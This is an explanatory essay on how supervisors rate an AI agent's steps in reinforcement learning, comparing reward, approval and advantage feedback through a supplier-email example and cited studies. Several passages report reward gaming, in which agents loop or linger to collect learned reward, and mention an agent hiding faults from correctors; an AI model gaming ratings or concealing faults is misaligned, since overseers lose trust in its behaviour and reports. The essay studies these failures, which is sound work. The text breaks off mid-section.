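# Rating an AI agent's individual steps when their consequences are unknown

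## The supervisor's problem

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a numerical score for how well it did, and the training algorithm adjusts the agent to make high-scoring actions more frequent. Many current AI agents are language models that read files, run code and write to people, and a single task can require dozens or hundreds of small actions.

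The supervisor is the person, or the person with AI help, whose judgments become the agent's training signal. A supervisor can judge the result at the end of a task or rate the agent's steps one at a time. A step is one action by the agent. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) place the boundary between steps where a reward arrives or where the environment responds in a way the agent could take into account.

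Rating steps is easiest where somebody can check them. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), labellers marked each step in solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, and they could see the correct final answer. The supervisor of an agent that acts in the world usually has no correct answer to check the agent's steps against.

Suppose an agent handles a supervisor's correspondence. When a supplier delivers late, the agent emails the supplier on the supervisor's behalf to ask for a discount. That evening, the supervisor has to choose a number to rate the email in the training software, without knowing whether the supplier will grant the discount or take offence.

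### The email in numbers

OpenAI's *Part 1*, the opening chapter of an introduction to reinforcement learning, gives the standard definitions, and the email can carry all of them.

The state is a complete description of the situation in which the agent acts. Here it includes the correspondence so far, the contract and the supplier's mood, which the agent cannot see. An action is whatever the agent does in that state. Suppose the agent can either send the email or hold it as a draft for the supervisor to rewrite. The policy is the rule the agent uses to pick an action, and it may involve chance. For example, at the start of training, this agent sends the email half the time and holds it the other half.

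A reward is the number given to a single step. Suppose the reward is 0 when the agent sends the email and, one step later, 10 if the reply grants the discount or −5 if it starts a quarrel. If the agent holds the draft, the supervisor's own cautious version reliably brings a reward of 2 one step later. The return is the sum of the rewards over the whole episode. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, can shrink later rewards in this sum. A reward one step away is multiplied by γ, and a reward two steps away by γ². With γ = 0.9, sending the email gives a return of 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 if the reply grants the discount, and −4.5 if it starts a quarrel.

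The action value, written Q, is the return to expect after taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy from then on. If six in ten such emails win the discount, then

Q(send) = 0 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−5)) = 3.6

Q(hold) = 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8

The policy chooses each of the two actions half the time, so its average Q in this state is 2.7. An action's advantage is its Q minus that average, which is +0.9 for sending and −0.9 for holding.

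So the supervisor could defend an entry of 0, 3.6 or 0.9 for the same email on the same evening, and 9 or −4.5 after the reply. Both the 3.6 and the 0.9 assume a six-in-ten chance of a good reply, but the supervisor doesn't know that chance. If the chance is p, Q(send) is 13.5p − 4.5, and sending beats holding only when p is above about 0.47. If the supervisor knows only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7, Q(send) could be anywhere from −0.45 to 4.95, a range that easily includes the 1.8 for holding.

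### Feedback and training

With reward feedback, the supervisor rates what has happened at a step, and training adds that rating to later ones. The rating is 0 on the evening of the email and either 10 or −5 when the reply arrives.

With approval feedback, the supervisor's rating of a step includes their forecast of its later effects. On that same evening, a supervisor who believed the six-in-ten figure could rate sending 3.6 and holding 1.8.

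Ordinary training adjusts each action by its own rating plus the discounted ratings that follow. The 10 for a good reply therefore adds 9 to the total for the decision to send.

Myopic training adjusts each action only by its own rating, which is equivalent to setting the discount factor γ to 0. If an agent sends an email and gets a good reply, the reply therefore doesn't reinforce sending the email.

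Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) define approval precisely in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*. They write δ(s, a) for the supervisor's approval of action a in state s, and require only that δ(s, a₁) be greater than δ(s, a₂) whenever the supervisor prefers a₁ to a₂ in that state. The numbers need not estimate a return, so 0.7 and 0.2 would work as well as 3.6 and 1.8. Because approval already accounts for consequences, Uesato and colleagues train the agent myopically, to maximise only its immediate approval. Farquhar and colleagues later tested this combination as a guard against behaviour that earns high ratings without deserving them. Myopic training would not work with reward feedback, because sending and holding would each get an immediate reward of 0 and the agent would learn nothing about either.

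Uesato and colleagues prove their theorems under the assumption that the user knows the environment well enough that taking the most approved action at every step also yields the highest expected return. The supervisor rating the email does not know the environment that well. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption is a simplification, and their experiments use a synthetic approval signal that satisfies it.

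### Approval in place of a goal

In 2014, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed building the whole agent around approval. His essay, now on Arbital as *Approval directed agents*, describes a human overseer called Hugh and an agent called Arthur. For each possible action, Arthur estimates the rating between 0 and 1 that Hugh would give if he understood the situation and had a few hours to think. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, usually without a real rating from Hugh. In the version closest to present-day training, Hugh occasionally rates a possible action from some past moment, and Arthur updates its predictions.

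Christiano proposed approval-directed agents as an alternative to agents that pursue goals, which many researchers expected to predominate. He worried that a capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would end up working against its users and would have a motive to hide the fault from anyone who would correct it. Evaluating outcomes directly is also hard for an overseer, who must in principle be able to judge the entire future that the agent might bring about. With approval, the overseer judges one action in one situation, at the time the situation comes up. Mistakes also look milder. If Hugh, the overseer, is apathetic and rates superficially, Arthur, the agent, will do its work carelessly, and somebody will soon notice.

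The essay also describes a drawback: the highest-rated action may not be the best one. In chess, Arthur will play the moves Hugh thinks are good, even when better moves exist. Arthur acts only when an action looks good to both of them, so the less able of the two limits the quality of every decision. Suppose an odd joke in the first line of the email would charm this supplier, but Hugh cannot see why. Arthur will leave the joke out, even if it foresees the supplier's reaction.

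Christiano suggested several ways to raise the cap. Arthur can predict the rating Hugh would give if he had a long time, assistants, powerful computers and even hindsight. Hugh can rate smaller pieces of the work, such as which lines of a chess game to explore, which he may judge better than the move itself. Arthur can also advise Hugh and help him oversee a more capable successor. These methods don't remove the cap, and one of Christiano's biggest concerns was whether an approval-directed agent can be as useful as a goal-directed one without an extremely powerful overseer. He was "cautiously optimistic" about this. He was less sure that anyone could build an intelligent agent of this sort without reintroducing goals internally, since Arthur might pursue goals while predicting Hugh.

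In one passage of the essay, Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes that Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh always gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back 0.01, so Arthur drives. Christiano suggests that Hugh give a high rating only to a crossing that Arthur knew to be safe. He also suggests matching the ratings to the stakes, with a very low rating for driving onto a doomed bridge and only a small deduction for needless caution. If turning back gets 0.995 whether or not the bridge holds, and the ratings for driving stay the same, Arthur turns back because 0.995 is higher than 0.99. Hugh still ranks the two actions in the same order in each case, but the different gaps between the ratings change Arthur's choice.

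Christiano later grouped approval-directed agents with imitation learners, which do what the user would tell them to do, and narrow value learners, which do what the user would prefer them to do. He called them all act-based agents. They serve the user's short-term instrumental preferences, meaning what the user would, on reflection, want done next given their goals. Christiano illustrated the range from narrow to broad preferences with a chess player who thinks castling looks best, does not want to lose the bishop, wants to win the game and also wants a fulfilling life. In the email example, the narrow end is a civil second paragraph and the broad end is a business that survives. Christiano admitted that he could not say which differences along this range were important.

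Act-based agents share the old drawback that they "only have as much foresight as the user", according to the essay on Arbital. Christiano thought this was in some sense also why they were robust, because even a vague understanding of people is enough to guess that the user would not approve of being killed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, another alignment researcher, objected that a system predicting human approval might settle on a generalisation such as "people approve of whatever maximises expected utility", get the utility slightly wrong, and do something irreversible. Christiano replied that any human would find such a prediction comically bad, and that the question was how hard it would be for a machine to notice. Ryan Carey added in the comments that the reassurance holds for actions people ordinarily take, but may fail when a system searches hard for whatever scores highest. Carey's qualification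 seems right, and it also applies to the supervisor of the email, because reinforcement learning is a search for actions that score highly.

### Three states of mind

Hugh, in the hypothetical, has a few hours and a view about every action, but the supervisor, who has an evening, may have no view at all. Suppose the supervisor uses the software to compare sending with holding, on a scale from 0 (hold) to 1 (send), and enters 0.5.

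That may be a well-informed judgment that the two options are equally good. In that case, the supervisor has seen hundreds of such emails go to suppliers like this one, knows that a little under half of them win the discount, and has worked out that sending the email and holding it have the same expected value.

It may mean "I cannot tell which is better". The supplier is new, and the supervisor has no reason to think the chance of a good reply is closer to 0.3 than to 0.7.

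The supervisor may instead expect sending to be better but be unsure, and have typed 0.5 out of caution. The supplier has been accommodating before, so the best guess is 0.6. But 0.4 would not be very surprising, and at 0.4 sending is worth 0.9, half as much as holding.

A strict Bayesian, who turns every uncertainty into a probability, may deny that "I cannot tell" is a separate state. If they spread their belief evenly over all chances from 0 to 1, the average chance is 0.5 and Q(send) is 2.25, so sending rates slightly higher. The arithmetic is correct, but the 2.25 comes from the choice to spread belief evenly and uses no information about the supplier. In the training data, it looks the same as a 2.25 calculated from a hundred replies.

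Existing labelling schemes distinguish some of these states and merge others. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), people watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of an agent's behaviour. They could pick one clip, call the two equally good, or report that they could not compare them. A tie was recorded as an even split between the clips, and an incomparable pair was left out of the data. This scheme separates equality from ignorance but does not record doubt, because a hesitant choice got the same full weight as a confident one. *Weak Human Preference Supervision For Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) criticises labels of 0, 0.5 and 1 for leaving out how much a person prefers one option, and lets people enter any value between 0 and 1. But a value such as 0.87 could still come from someone certain of a modest difference or someone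 fairly confident of a large one.

Schemes for rating single steps can be cruder. The labelling instructions in *ATTNPO* (2026) sort a model's reasoning steps into necessary, redundant and uncertain. "Uncertain" covers a step with both useful and useless content, a reasonable exploration off the main line, and a step that the labeller cannot classify, and nobody can tell from the label alone which was meant. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, "neutral" means that a step is correct, reasonable and easy to verify but makes no progress, so it isn't an option for undecided labellers either. Any step that falls short of this standard counts as negative. Taken literally, the instructions require labellers to mark down a computation they cannot easily check.

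### What the supervisor has to settle

A supervisor may rate how well a step went while the training algorithm treats the rating as a forecast, or the other way round. People do not reliably distinguish these two judgments. Most work on learning from comparisons assumes that people choose between stretches of behaviour by adding up the rewards within each. *SP3O* (2026) observes that the preference also depends on where a stretch ends, so it adds to the sum a noisy estimate of what the behaviour shown will achieve next. In its example, an agent has to reach a goal, and people prefer a clip of it approaching the goal to one of it moving away, even when the average distance is the same in both.

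A supervisor who is unsure how to rate a step can enter a zero, a midpoint or a best guess, or leave the box empty. The training algorithm receives a different input in each case, and which of them is harmless depends on how the algorithm uses it.

A supervisor who enters approval has to trace a step's consequences in advance, by forecasting the supplier's reply. If the supervisor enters 0 and waits for the reply, that work is left to the training process. It then has to divide a 10 or a −5 among many earlier steps, from the search that found the delivery date to the sentence that asked for the money.

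## What a step rating means: reward, value or advantage

Suppose an agent has to walk from a state S0 through a state S1 to a goal. From S0 it can only step forward to S1. From S1 it can step forward to the goal, which ends the episode, or back to S0. The supervisor rates each forward step +1 and each backward step 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9.

If training treats these ratings as rewards and adds them up, walking straight to the goal returns 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9. Walking back and forth between S0 and S1 earns +1 on every other step, for ever:

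1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

The best policy is therefore never to finish. Under myopic training, the same ratings produce an agent that does finish, because in S1 it compares only 1 for going forward with 0 for going back. The ratings then work as action values, because each one already accounts for everything that follows from the step.

Whether the agent prefers the loop to the goal depends on the discount factor γ. In S1, stepping forward is worth 1, while turning back and circling forever is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which exceeds 1 when γ is above about 0.62. With γ at 0.5, the agent would walk to the goal even if training added up the ratings.

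The supervisor has ranked the actions correctly in both states. But a step from S0 to S1 is good only because it brings the agent closer to the goal. An agent that turns back loses that progress but keeps the +1.

### Advantages and shaped rewards

Suppose the task itself gives a reward of 1 for the step into the goal and 0 for every other step. Under the best policy, S1 is worth 1 and S0 is worth 0.9, because the goal is one step further away. Turning back in S1 is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, because it puts the agent in S0 one step later. The supervisor could build two other sets of numbers from these values, and neither makes looping worthwhile when training sums them.

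| | Rating | Advantage | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step from S0 to S1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Step from S1 to the goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Step from S1 back to S0 | 0 | −0.19 | −1 |
| Return from finishing | 1.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Return from looping for ever | 5.26 | −0.9 | 0 |

The advantages in the table compare each action with the best policy. The best policy would take both forward steps, so they get 0, and turning back gets 0.81 − 1 = −0.19. An agent that goes in a loop loses 0.19 on every circuit. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prove that advantages measured against any fixed policy, even a poor one, rank all policies in the same order as the true reward does. But the advantages have to be correct, which requires knowing how the environment responds to each action.

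The shaped rewards follow a rule that Ng, Harada and Russell published in 1999. The designer gives every state a number Φ, called its potential, and adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to the task reward of each step. In the table, Φ is 1 for S1 and 0 for both S0 and the goal; the rule requires it to be 0 for any state that ends an episode. Stepping from S0 into S1 then earns 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9. Stepping back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1, which is discounted to −0.9 because it comes one step later, so the circuit earns 0 in total.

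The same cancellation happens on every path, since each state's potential comes in with one step and goes out with the next. Only the potential of the starting state is left over:

shaped return = task return − Φ(starting state)

This difference is the same for every policy, so shaping cannot change which policy is best. A supervisor who noticed the loop could also remove it by setting a penalty of more than about 0.71 for stepping back, which makes finishing the better choice, but shaping with potentials also prevents loops that nobody noticed.

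The two repairs coincide if each state's potential is its value under the best policy. The step back then earns 0 + 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19, which is its advantage. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, point out that Ng, Harada and Russell singled out this potential as particularly desirable. With this potential, the agent has very little to learn, because the best action in each state is the one with the highest immediate reward.

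Farquhar and colleagues also describe their approval ratings as a kind of reward shaping. The ratings aren't guaranteed to cancel out when an agent loops back to an earlier state, but they don't need to, because myopic training never adds them up across steps.

### Converting approval into reward

Any set of approval ratings can be rewritten as rewards for ordinary training without changing the best policy. Write A(s, a) for the approval of action a in state s, and s′ for the state that follows. Define a reward

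r(s, a) = A(s, a) − γ E[max A(s′, a′)]

where the maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′, and E averages over the states that might follow. If s′ ends the episode, the second term is 0. The optimal action value Q* for any reward has to satisfy the equation

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[max Q*(s′, a′)]

Substituting A for Q* on the right-hand side gives A(s, a) − γ E[max A(s′, a′)] + γ E[max A(s′, a′)], which equals A(s, a), so A satisfies the equation. For γ below 1 the equation has only one solution, so A is the optimal action value for r. An agent that maximises the sum of these rewards picks the action with the highest A in every state, as does an agent that maximises only immediate approval.

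Critics of myopic training use this equivalence to argue that such training doesn't by itself prevent long-term planning. If the supervisor approves of actions for their distant effects, an agent can score well by working out those effects, whichever way it was trained. This argument is correct, but two training methods with the same best policy can still differ in what the supervisor has to do and in what happens when the supervisor makes a mistake.

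The email from the previous section shows how reward feedback and approval differ in what the supervisor needs to know. With a six-in-ten chance of a discount, the approval was 3.6 for sending and 1.8 for holding, and the rewards that arrive with the reply average 4. The converted reward for sending is therefore 3.6 − 0.9 × 4 = 0. For holding it is 1.8 − 0.9 × 2, which is also 0. A supervisor giving reward feedback would have entered these zeros on the evening of the email, without knowing anything about the supplier. To get the same zeros from approval, the supervisor needs the six-in-ten figure twice, once to set the approval and once to average over the replies. The agent then has to learn from experience during training what the supervisor had already worked out.

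The walk to the goal shows what happens when a supervisor enters ratings where training expects rewards. Correctly converted to rewards, the ratings of 1, 1 and 0 become 0.1 for the step from S0 to S1, 1 for the step into the goal and −0.9 for the step back. Finishing then returns 1, and looping returns about −3.74. Entering the original ratings instead overstates the rewards for the step from S0 to S1 and the step back by 0.9 each. An agent that finishes collects this excess once, which raises its return to 1.9, while an agent that loops collects it at every step. The excess from looping adds up to 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9 and raises the loop's return from −3.74 to 5.26.

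Under myopic training, overstating the approval of the backward step by 0.9 wouldn't change the agent's choice in S1, because raising it from 0 to 0.9 still leaves it below the 1 for going forward. An overstatement above 1 would change that choice, but it wouldn't give the agent more reason to move to S1 from other states.

### How people rate

Human ratings do produce loops of this kind. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone studied how heavily to discount future human ratings in tasks that end at a goal. They observed that people tend to give positive ratings. With little discounting (γ close to 1), this bias leads to what they call the "positive circuits" problem, in which an agent can earn more by going in circles than by finishing.

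The simplest solution is to discount future rewards heavily. TAMER, a method developed by Knox and Stone, learns to predict the rating a person would give each action and always takes the action with the highest predicted rating. It uses the ratings as action values, even if the person thinks of them as rewards.

In *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) changed the task instead, converting simple tasks that end at a goal into continuing ones. This reduced the problem and in some cases removed it. The three-state walk suggests why. If the step into the goal puts the agent straight back in S0, an agent that keeps finishing earns +1 on every step, for a return of 10, well above the 5.26 from looping. Knox and Stone describe the resulting method, VI-TAMER, as the first to learn successfully from a human trainer's rewards without being myopic. But positive ratings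 still caused problems in continuing tasks when training updated the states near the agent more often than distant ones. In the three-state walk, a wait of three steps before each restart also makes looping the better choice again, since repeated finishing then returns only about 4.64.

Ratings also depend on what the rater has come to expect. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. After each step, participants moved a slider between −50 and 50, with labels for treats and praise on one side and for scolding and a mild electric shock on the other.

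The dog was scripted to cut through the green squares, take a safe detour or take the shortest safe route on its first two walks, depending on the participant's group. On the third walk, every dog took the detour. MacGlashan and colleagues compared ratings of the first step of that walk, which was the same for everyone. The average rating was 9.8 among people whose dog had cut through the green squares, −18.3 among those whose dog had already taken the detour, and −10.8 among those whose dog had taken the shortest safe route.

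If participants had rated the action by itself, the rating should not have changed sign. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a good model of human feedback, because it measures an action against the agent's current policy. The sign change supports this conclusion, but the sizes of the ratings fit it less well. A dog that repeats its usual detour is following its policy exactly, so the advantage of the step is 0, yet the participants who saw this gave the lowest average rating. Some of them may have been comparing the dog's route with the best one.

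If a rating means advantage, a supervisor should praise a good step less as the agent takes it more often. The advantage of sending the email was 0.9 when the agent sent half of all such emails. It falls to 0.18 when the agent sends nine in ten, and to 0 when it always sends them. At that point, the supervisor can stop praising good emails and still think as highly of them as before.

MacGlashan and colleagues built a training algorithm, COACH, that uses each rating as an estimate of the advantage and adjusts the policy directly. They compared it with TAMER on a small wheeled robot with a camera. In one test, the robot was supposed to stay still whenever a ball was in view and drive forward if it saw only a cylinder. The trainer taught TAMER to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, then taught it to drive forward for the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly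 stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward. The single reward was smaller than the earlier total, so TAMER lowered its predicted rating for staying until it fell below the one for driving forward. Under COACH, the same reward would have made the robot more likely to stay.

With COACH, the robot learned all five behaviours the trainer tried to teach it, each in under two minutes, but with TAMER it learned only the three simpler ones. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew how COACH worked, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well an ordinary supervisor would do.

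### Preferences that express regret

A supervisor who compares stretches of behaviour, instead of rating steps, can run into the same confusion. Most methods give each step a score and assume that the larger the difference between two stretches, the more reliably people choose the higher total:

P(first preferred to second) = σ(total score of first − total score of second)

The function σ turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1, and turns a difference of zero into one half. Knox and colleagues compare two definitions of a step's score. In the partial-return model, the score is the step's reward. In the regret model, it is the step's advantage under the best policy, which is 0 for a best action and negative for any other. A stretch of steps therefore loses points each time the agent takes an action worse than the best available.

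In their example, every step has a reward of −1 and an agent is trying to finish quickly. Two clips, each two steps long, have the same partial return of −2. The agent makes only the best moves in one clip, for a regret of 0, and wastes time in the other, for a regret of 4. Under the partial-return model, people are equally likely to choose either clip. Under the regret model, they usually choose the efficient one, as most readers probably would. Knox and colleagues had found in earlier work that the regret model also fits human preference data better than the partial-return model does.

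The usual training procedure nonetheless assumes partial return. If people are actually expressing regret, the procedure learns advantages and then passes them to reinforcement learning as rewards. This is harmless when the advantages are exact, as the middle column of the table above illustrates. But the learned advantages are only approximate, and they may all be off by the same constant. Comparisons between clips of equal length can't reveal this error, because adding the same constant to every step's score doesn't change how the clips compare.

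The constant can matter when training adds up the scores. If we add 0.2 to each of the three advantages in the table, finishing now returns 0.38 and looping returns 1.1, because the looping agent collects the extra 0.2 forever. Looping returns more than finishing for any constant above about 0.11.

Knox and colleagues reduce the problem by letting some clips run past the end of the episode, where the agent stays in the final state and gets no reward. These clips pull the learned score of the best action in each state towards 0, though not all the way. The researchers then ran 1,080 trials in 90 small grid environments, with artificial preferences generated from the regret model. They compared agents that added up the learned advantages with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 trials. Agents that add up advantages never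 finish when a loop has a positive total, so Knox and colleagues had used the presence or absence of such loops to predict which kind would do better. Their prediction was correct in 73 of the 75 trials, and in the other two both agents were close to optimal.

The mistake also has a benefit. Agents trained faster on the learned advantages than on the true reward, because the advantages immediately indicate whether an action was good.

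Knox and colleagues apply the same interpretation to language models such as ChatGPT. Developers train a model of human preferences on single responses, then train the language model to maximise the score of each response without regard to later turns. Ignoring later turns is hard to justify if the scores are rewards, but does no harm if they are advantages, because the highest-scoring response is then already the best one for the conversation as a whole. This interpretation depends on people knowing which response is best for the conversation, which the grid experiments do not test.

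### Separating goals from beliefs

Regret depends on what the rater believes about the world. Suppose the supervisor wrongly believes the supplier enjoys hard bargaining, and so prefers an aggressive email to a polite one. The training algorithm has data on how suppliers respond and assumes the supervisor knows it too, so it infers that the supervisor likes aggressive emails for their own sake.

Marklund and Van Roy propose a model that allows for mistaken beliefs. They score a stretch of behaviour by its bootstrapped return,

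r(first step) + … + r(last step) + V(final state)

where V is the rater's own estimate of what will follow. The *SP3O* method from the previous section adds a similar estimate. Marklund and Van Roy do not assume that V is accurate. The training algorithm learns r and V together from the comparisons, then discards V and trains the agent on r.

They illustrate this with a robot that should reach a treasure quickly and gets a penalty of 1 per step. In one clip, the robot gets a penalty of 1 and ends at the left edge of the grid. In the other, it gets a penalty of 2 and makes progress towards the treasure. People who think the left edge is a dead end prefer the second clip, while those who think the robot will leave on the left and reappear on the right, close to the treasure, prefer the first. If an algorithm knows the edge is a dead end and uses a regret model, it would infer that people who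 chose the first clip want the robot at the left edge. With the bootstrapped model, the algorithm would attribute their choice to a high V at that edge and could still infer that they want the robot to reach the treasure.

Marklund and Van Roy prove that this works if some reward function expresses the rater's preferences over complete futures, and if the rater prefers one stretch to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. The imagined future can be wrong, but the rater must imagine that the stretch's influence eventually fades. Then, if r and V together reproduce all of the rater's choices, r ranks complete futures correctly.

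They tested the model on two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5 × 5 grid. One believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. Both compared random clips three states long. The algorithm recovered the same reward function from either person's choices, with a typical error of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 after about 15,000 comparisons. That is a lot of comparisons for 25 squares, and real people won't follow the model exactly, as the simulated people did.

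The bootstrapped model also works if people choose by partial return, since the algorithm can learn a value function that is 0 everywhere. But if people choose by regret and are wrong about the world, none of the three models recovers their goals.

The separation is hardest when most of what a rater cares about lies in the future. The email is an extreme case, because on the evening it goes out its reward is 0 and the supervisor's whole opinion of it is a forecast. When Marklund and Van Roy multiplied one simulated person's V by 2, 4 and 8, learning slowed markedly. It sped up again when both clips in a pair ended in the same state, because V is then the same for both and cancels out. Similarly, a supervisor could compare two exchanges with the supplier that both ended in the same discount, one polite and one threatening. Their preference would reflect how they want the agent to behave, whatever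 they believe about suppliers. But they can make this comparison only after the replies arrive.

### Means treated as ends

If training ignores V, the rater's forecasts end up in the reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how harmful this can be with another three-state example. An agent waits in a common state, where the reward is 0. Whenever it tries to leave, it succeeds with a small probability ε and reaches an intermediate state, where the reward is −1. From there it can stay or move to the goal, where it receives a large reward M before returning to the common state. The supervisor wants a high average reward per step.

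If M = 100 and ε = 0.01, an agent that always moves on spends about 98% of its time waiting, but the occasional reward of 100 brings its average to about 0.97 per step. Suppose the learned reward is correct except in the intermediate state, where it is 5 instead of −1 because the rater gives credit for being close to the goal. Staying there earns 5 per step, while moving on earns an average of about 1.03 because it sends the agent back to the long wait. So the agent stays, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest that any policy can achieve.

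Marklund and colleagues prove that if the learned reward includes any fixed share of V above zero, however small, the agent that maximises that reward will stay in the intermediate state for ever when M is large enough and ε is small enough.

They also show how such a reward can arise. Suppose people compare single steps from the same state and choose by bootstrapped return, but the algorithm assumes they choose by partial return. With unlimited data covering all the states, the learned reward is then V, up to a constant. If people compare longer stretches, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value. Judging one step at a time is therefore the worst case if training then adds up the judgments.

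This only seems to conflict with the finding by Knox and colleagues that advantages are safe to use as rewards. A value describes how good the agent's position is, so an agent in a good position can collect it again on every step. An advantage compares an action with the best one available. Staying in the intermediate state has a negative advantage, because moving on would have been better.

Similar behaviour appeared when Ibarz and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Atari games using learned rewards. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to cross a ladder to fetch a key. It climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because it was already earning learned reward for being close to the key. Designers who write rewards by hand have made the same mistake. In a boat-racing game, an agent that earned points for hitting targets circled through the same ones and never completed a lap. An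 agent learning to ride a bicycle earned rewards for moving closer to its destination, and it circled the destination indefinitely.

Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment vulnerable: the agent cannot visit the most rewarding states often, and it can easily revisit states with a high value but a reward well below average. Their proofs cover only the three-state example, and they expect real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value. But the negotiation with the supplier could easily meet both conditions. The supplier will grant a discount on a late delivery only once, but it may reply any number of times that it is considering one. If the supervisor rates each such reply as progress and training adds up the ratings, the agent has a reason to prolong the negotiation.

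## Indifference, ignorance and strength of preference

A supervisor who gives approval has to put a number on consequences that have not happened yet. The usual rule in decision theory is to rate an action by its expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible consequences, each multiplied by its probability. The 3.6 for sending the email came from this rule.

Under this rule, being sure that an action is better is different from thinking it much better. Suppose an action has a 0.9 chance of turning out better than the alternative by 1 and a 0.1 chance of turning out worse by 20. The expected difference is

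0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−20) = −1.1

Although the action is probably better, the supervisor should still rate it below the alternative. If the bad outcome were worse by only 5, the expected difference would be +0.4 at the same confidence.

In Christiano's bridge example, too, Arthur's choice changed when the gaps between Hugh's ratings changed, even though their order stayed the same. But Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) point out in *ResponseRank* that training on human comparisons typically records only which option people preferred, not by how much.

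### When a tie is premature

Suppose the supplier is more volatile, so that sending the email is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, while not sending it is worth 0. The expected value of sending is then also 0, so a supervisor who compares the two expected values can correctly record a tie.

But the agent may have a third option. It could first ask the supplier's account manager whether the company ever gives discounts for late deliveries, at a cost of 1 in time and goodwill. If the answer is reliable, the agent will send the email only when sending is worth +10, so asking first is worth

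0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 − 1 = 4

A second supervisor, who knows this supplier well and is certain that the email would change nothing, would also rate sending and not sending equally. But they would rate asking first at −1, because there is nothing to find out, which is 5 below the first supervisor's rating. Expected-value ratings therefore distinguish ignorance from indifference only for actions that gather information. If the rating software offers only "send" and "hold", the training data won't include the distinction.

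If the account manager gives the right answer with probability q, asking first is worth 10q − 6, so it beats both sending and not sending whenever q is above 0.6.

### Zeros and blanks

Many agents learn by policy-gradient training, which makes each action the agent tries more likely in proportion to its rating. Averaged over the actions the policy might take, the change is

Σ π(a) r(a) ∇log π(a)

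Here π(a) is the probability of action a, r(a) is its rating, and ∇log π(a) is the direction in which to adjust the agent's parameters to make action a more likely. If every action gets the same rating c, the sum equals c∇Σπ(a), which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. Equal ratings therefore don't change the policy on average, whether they are all 0 or all 0.6. A single sample rated 0.6 still shifts the policy towards the action the agent took, but these shifts cancel out over many samples.

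To reduce this noise, most algorithms subtract an average rating before they update the policy, which can turn a zero into a penalty. Suppose the agent drafts five versions of an email. The supervisor rates four of them 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and enters 0 for the fifth because they can't judge it. Subtracting the average of 0.6 leaves the best draft with 0.3 and the fifth with −0.6, so the strongest signal in the batch comes from the draft on which the supervisor meant to give no opinion.

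If the software drops the fifth draft instead, the average of the others is 0.75, and the fifth is neither encouraged nor discouraged directly. Entering 0.75 for the fifth would also work, but the supervisor can't know that number until after rating the others.

With reward feedback, a zero on the evening of the email is harmless, because training adds the later 10 or −5 before subtracting the average.

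### Scores learned from comparisons

A supervisor who compares options supplies data to a model like those in the previous section, where the gap between two scores sets the probability that people prefer one option to the other. Bradley and Terry published the standard version in 1952. For options A and B with scores s_A and s_B, it is

P(A preferred to B) = σ(s_A − s_B), where σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d))

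According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), most reward models, which learn from people's comparisons to score a language model's responses, use this formula. The same work warns that labellers make these comparisons under time pressure and possible ambiguity, and may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

Let z be the supervisor's label, with 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for an even split, and let d be the gap between the two scores. Training looks for scores that make the quantity −z log σ(d) − (1 − z) log σ(−d) as small as possible. For a single pair, the smallest value is at

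d = log(z / (1 − z))

A label of 0.5 sets a target gap of 0 between the two scores. If the model currently scores sending above holding by 2, it predicts that people will choose sending 88% of the time, and training on the label pulls the scores together until the prediction is 50%. An omitted comparison adds nothing to the sum, so the gap depends on other comparisons and on how the model generalises.

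A label of 0.9 sets a target gap of log 9, or about 2.2, whether the supervisor is 90% confident or has a fairly strong preference. In the gamble at the start of this section, a supervisor who enters 0.9 because the action will probably turn out better gives it a lead of 2.2, although its expected value is 1.1 lower than the alternative's. A label of 1 sets no finite target, so training keeps pushing the scores apart for as long as it runs. A supervisor who is certain that one draft is better because it spells the supplier's name correctly can therefore create a larger gap than one who sees a 10% risk of disaster.

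Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, show why more data of this kind wouldn't help. They divide the gap by a noise scale q, which is large when people choose inconsistently:

P(A preferred to B) = σ((r_A − r_B) / q)

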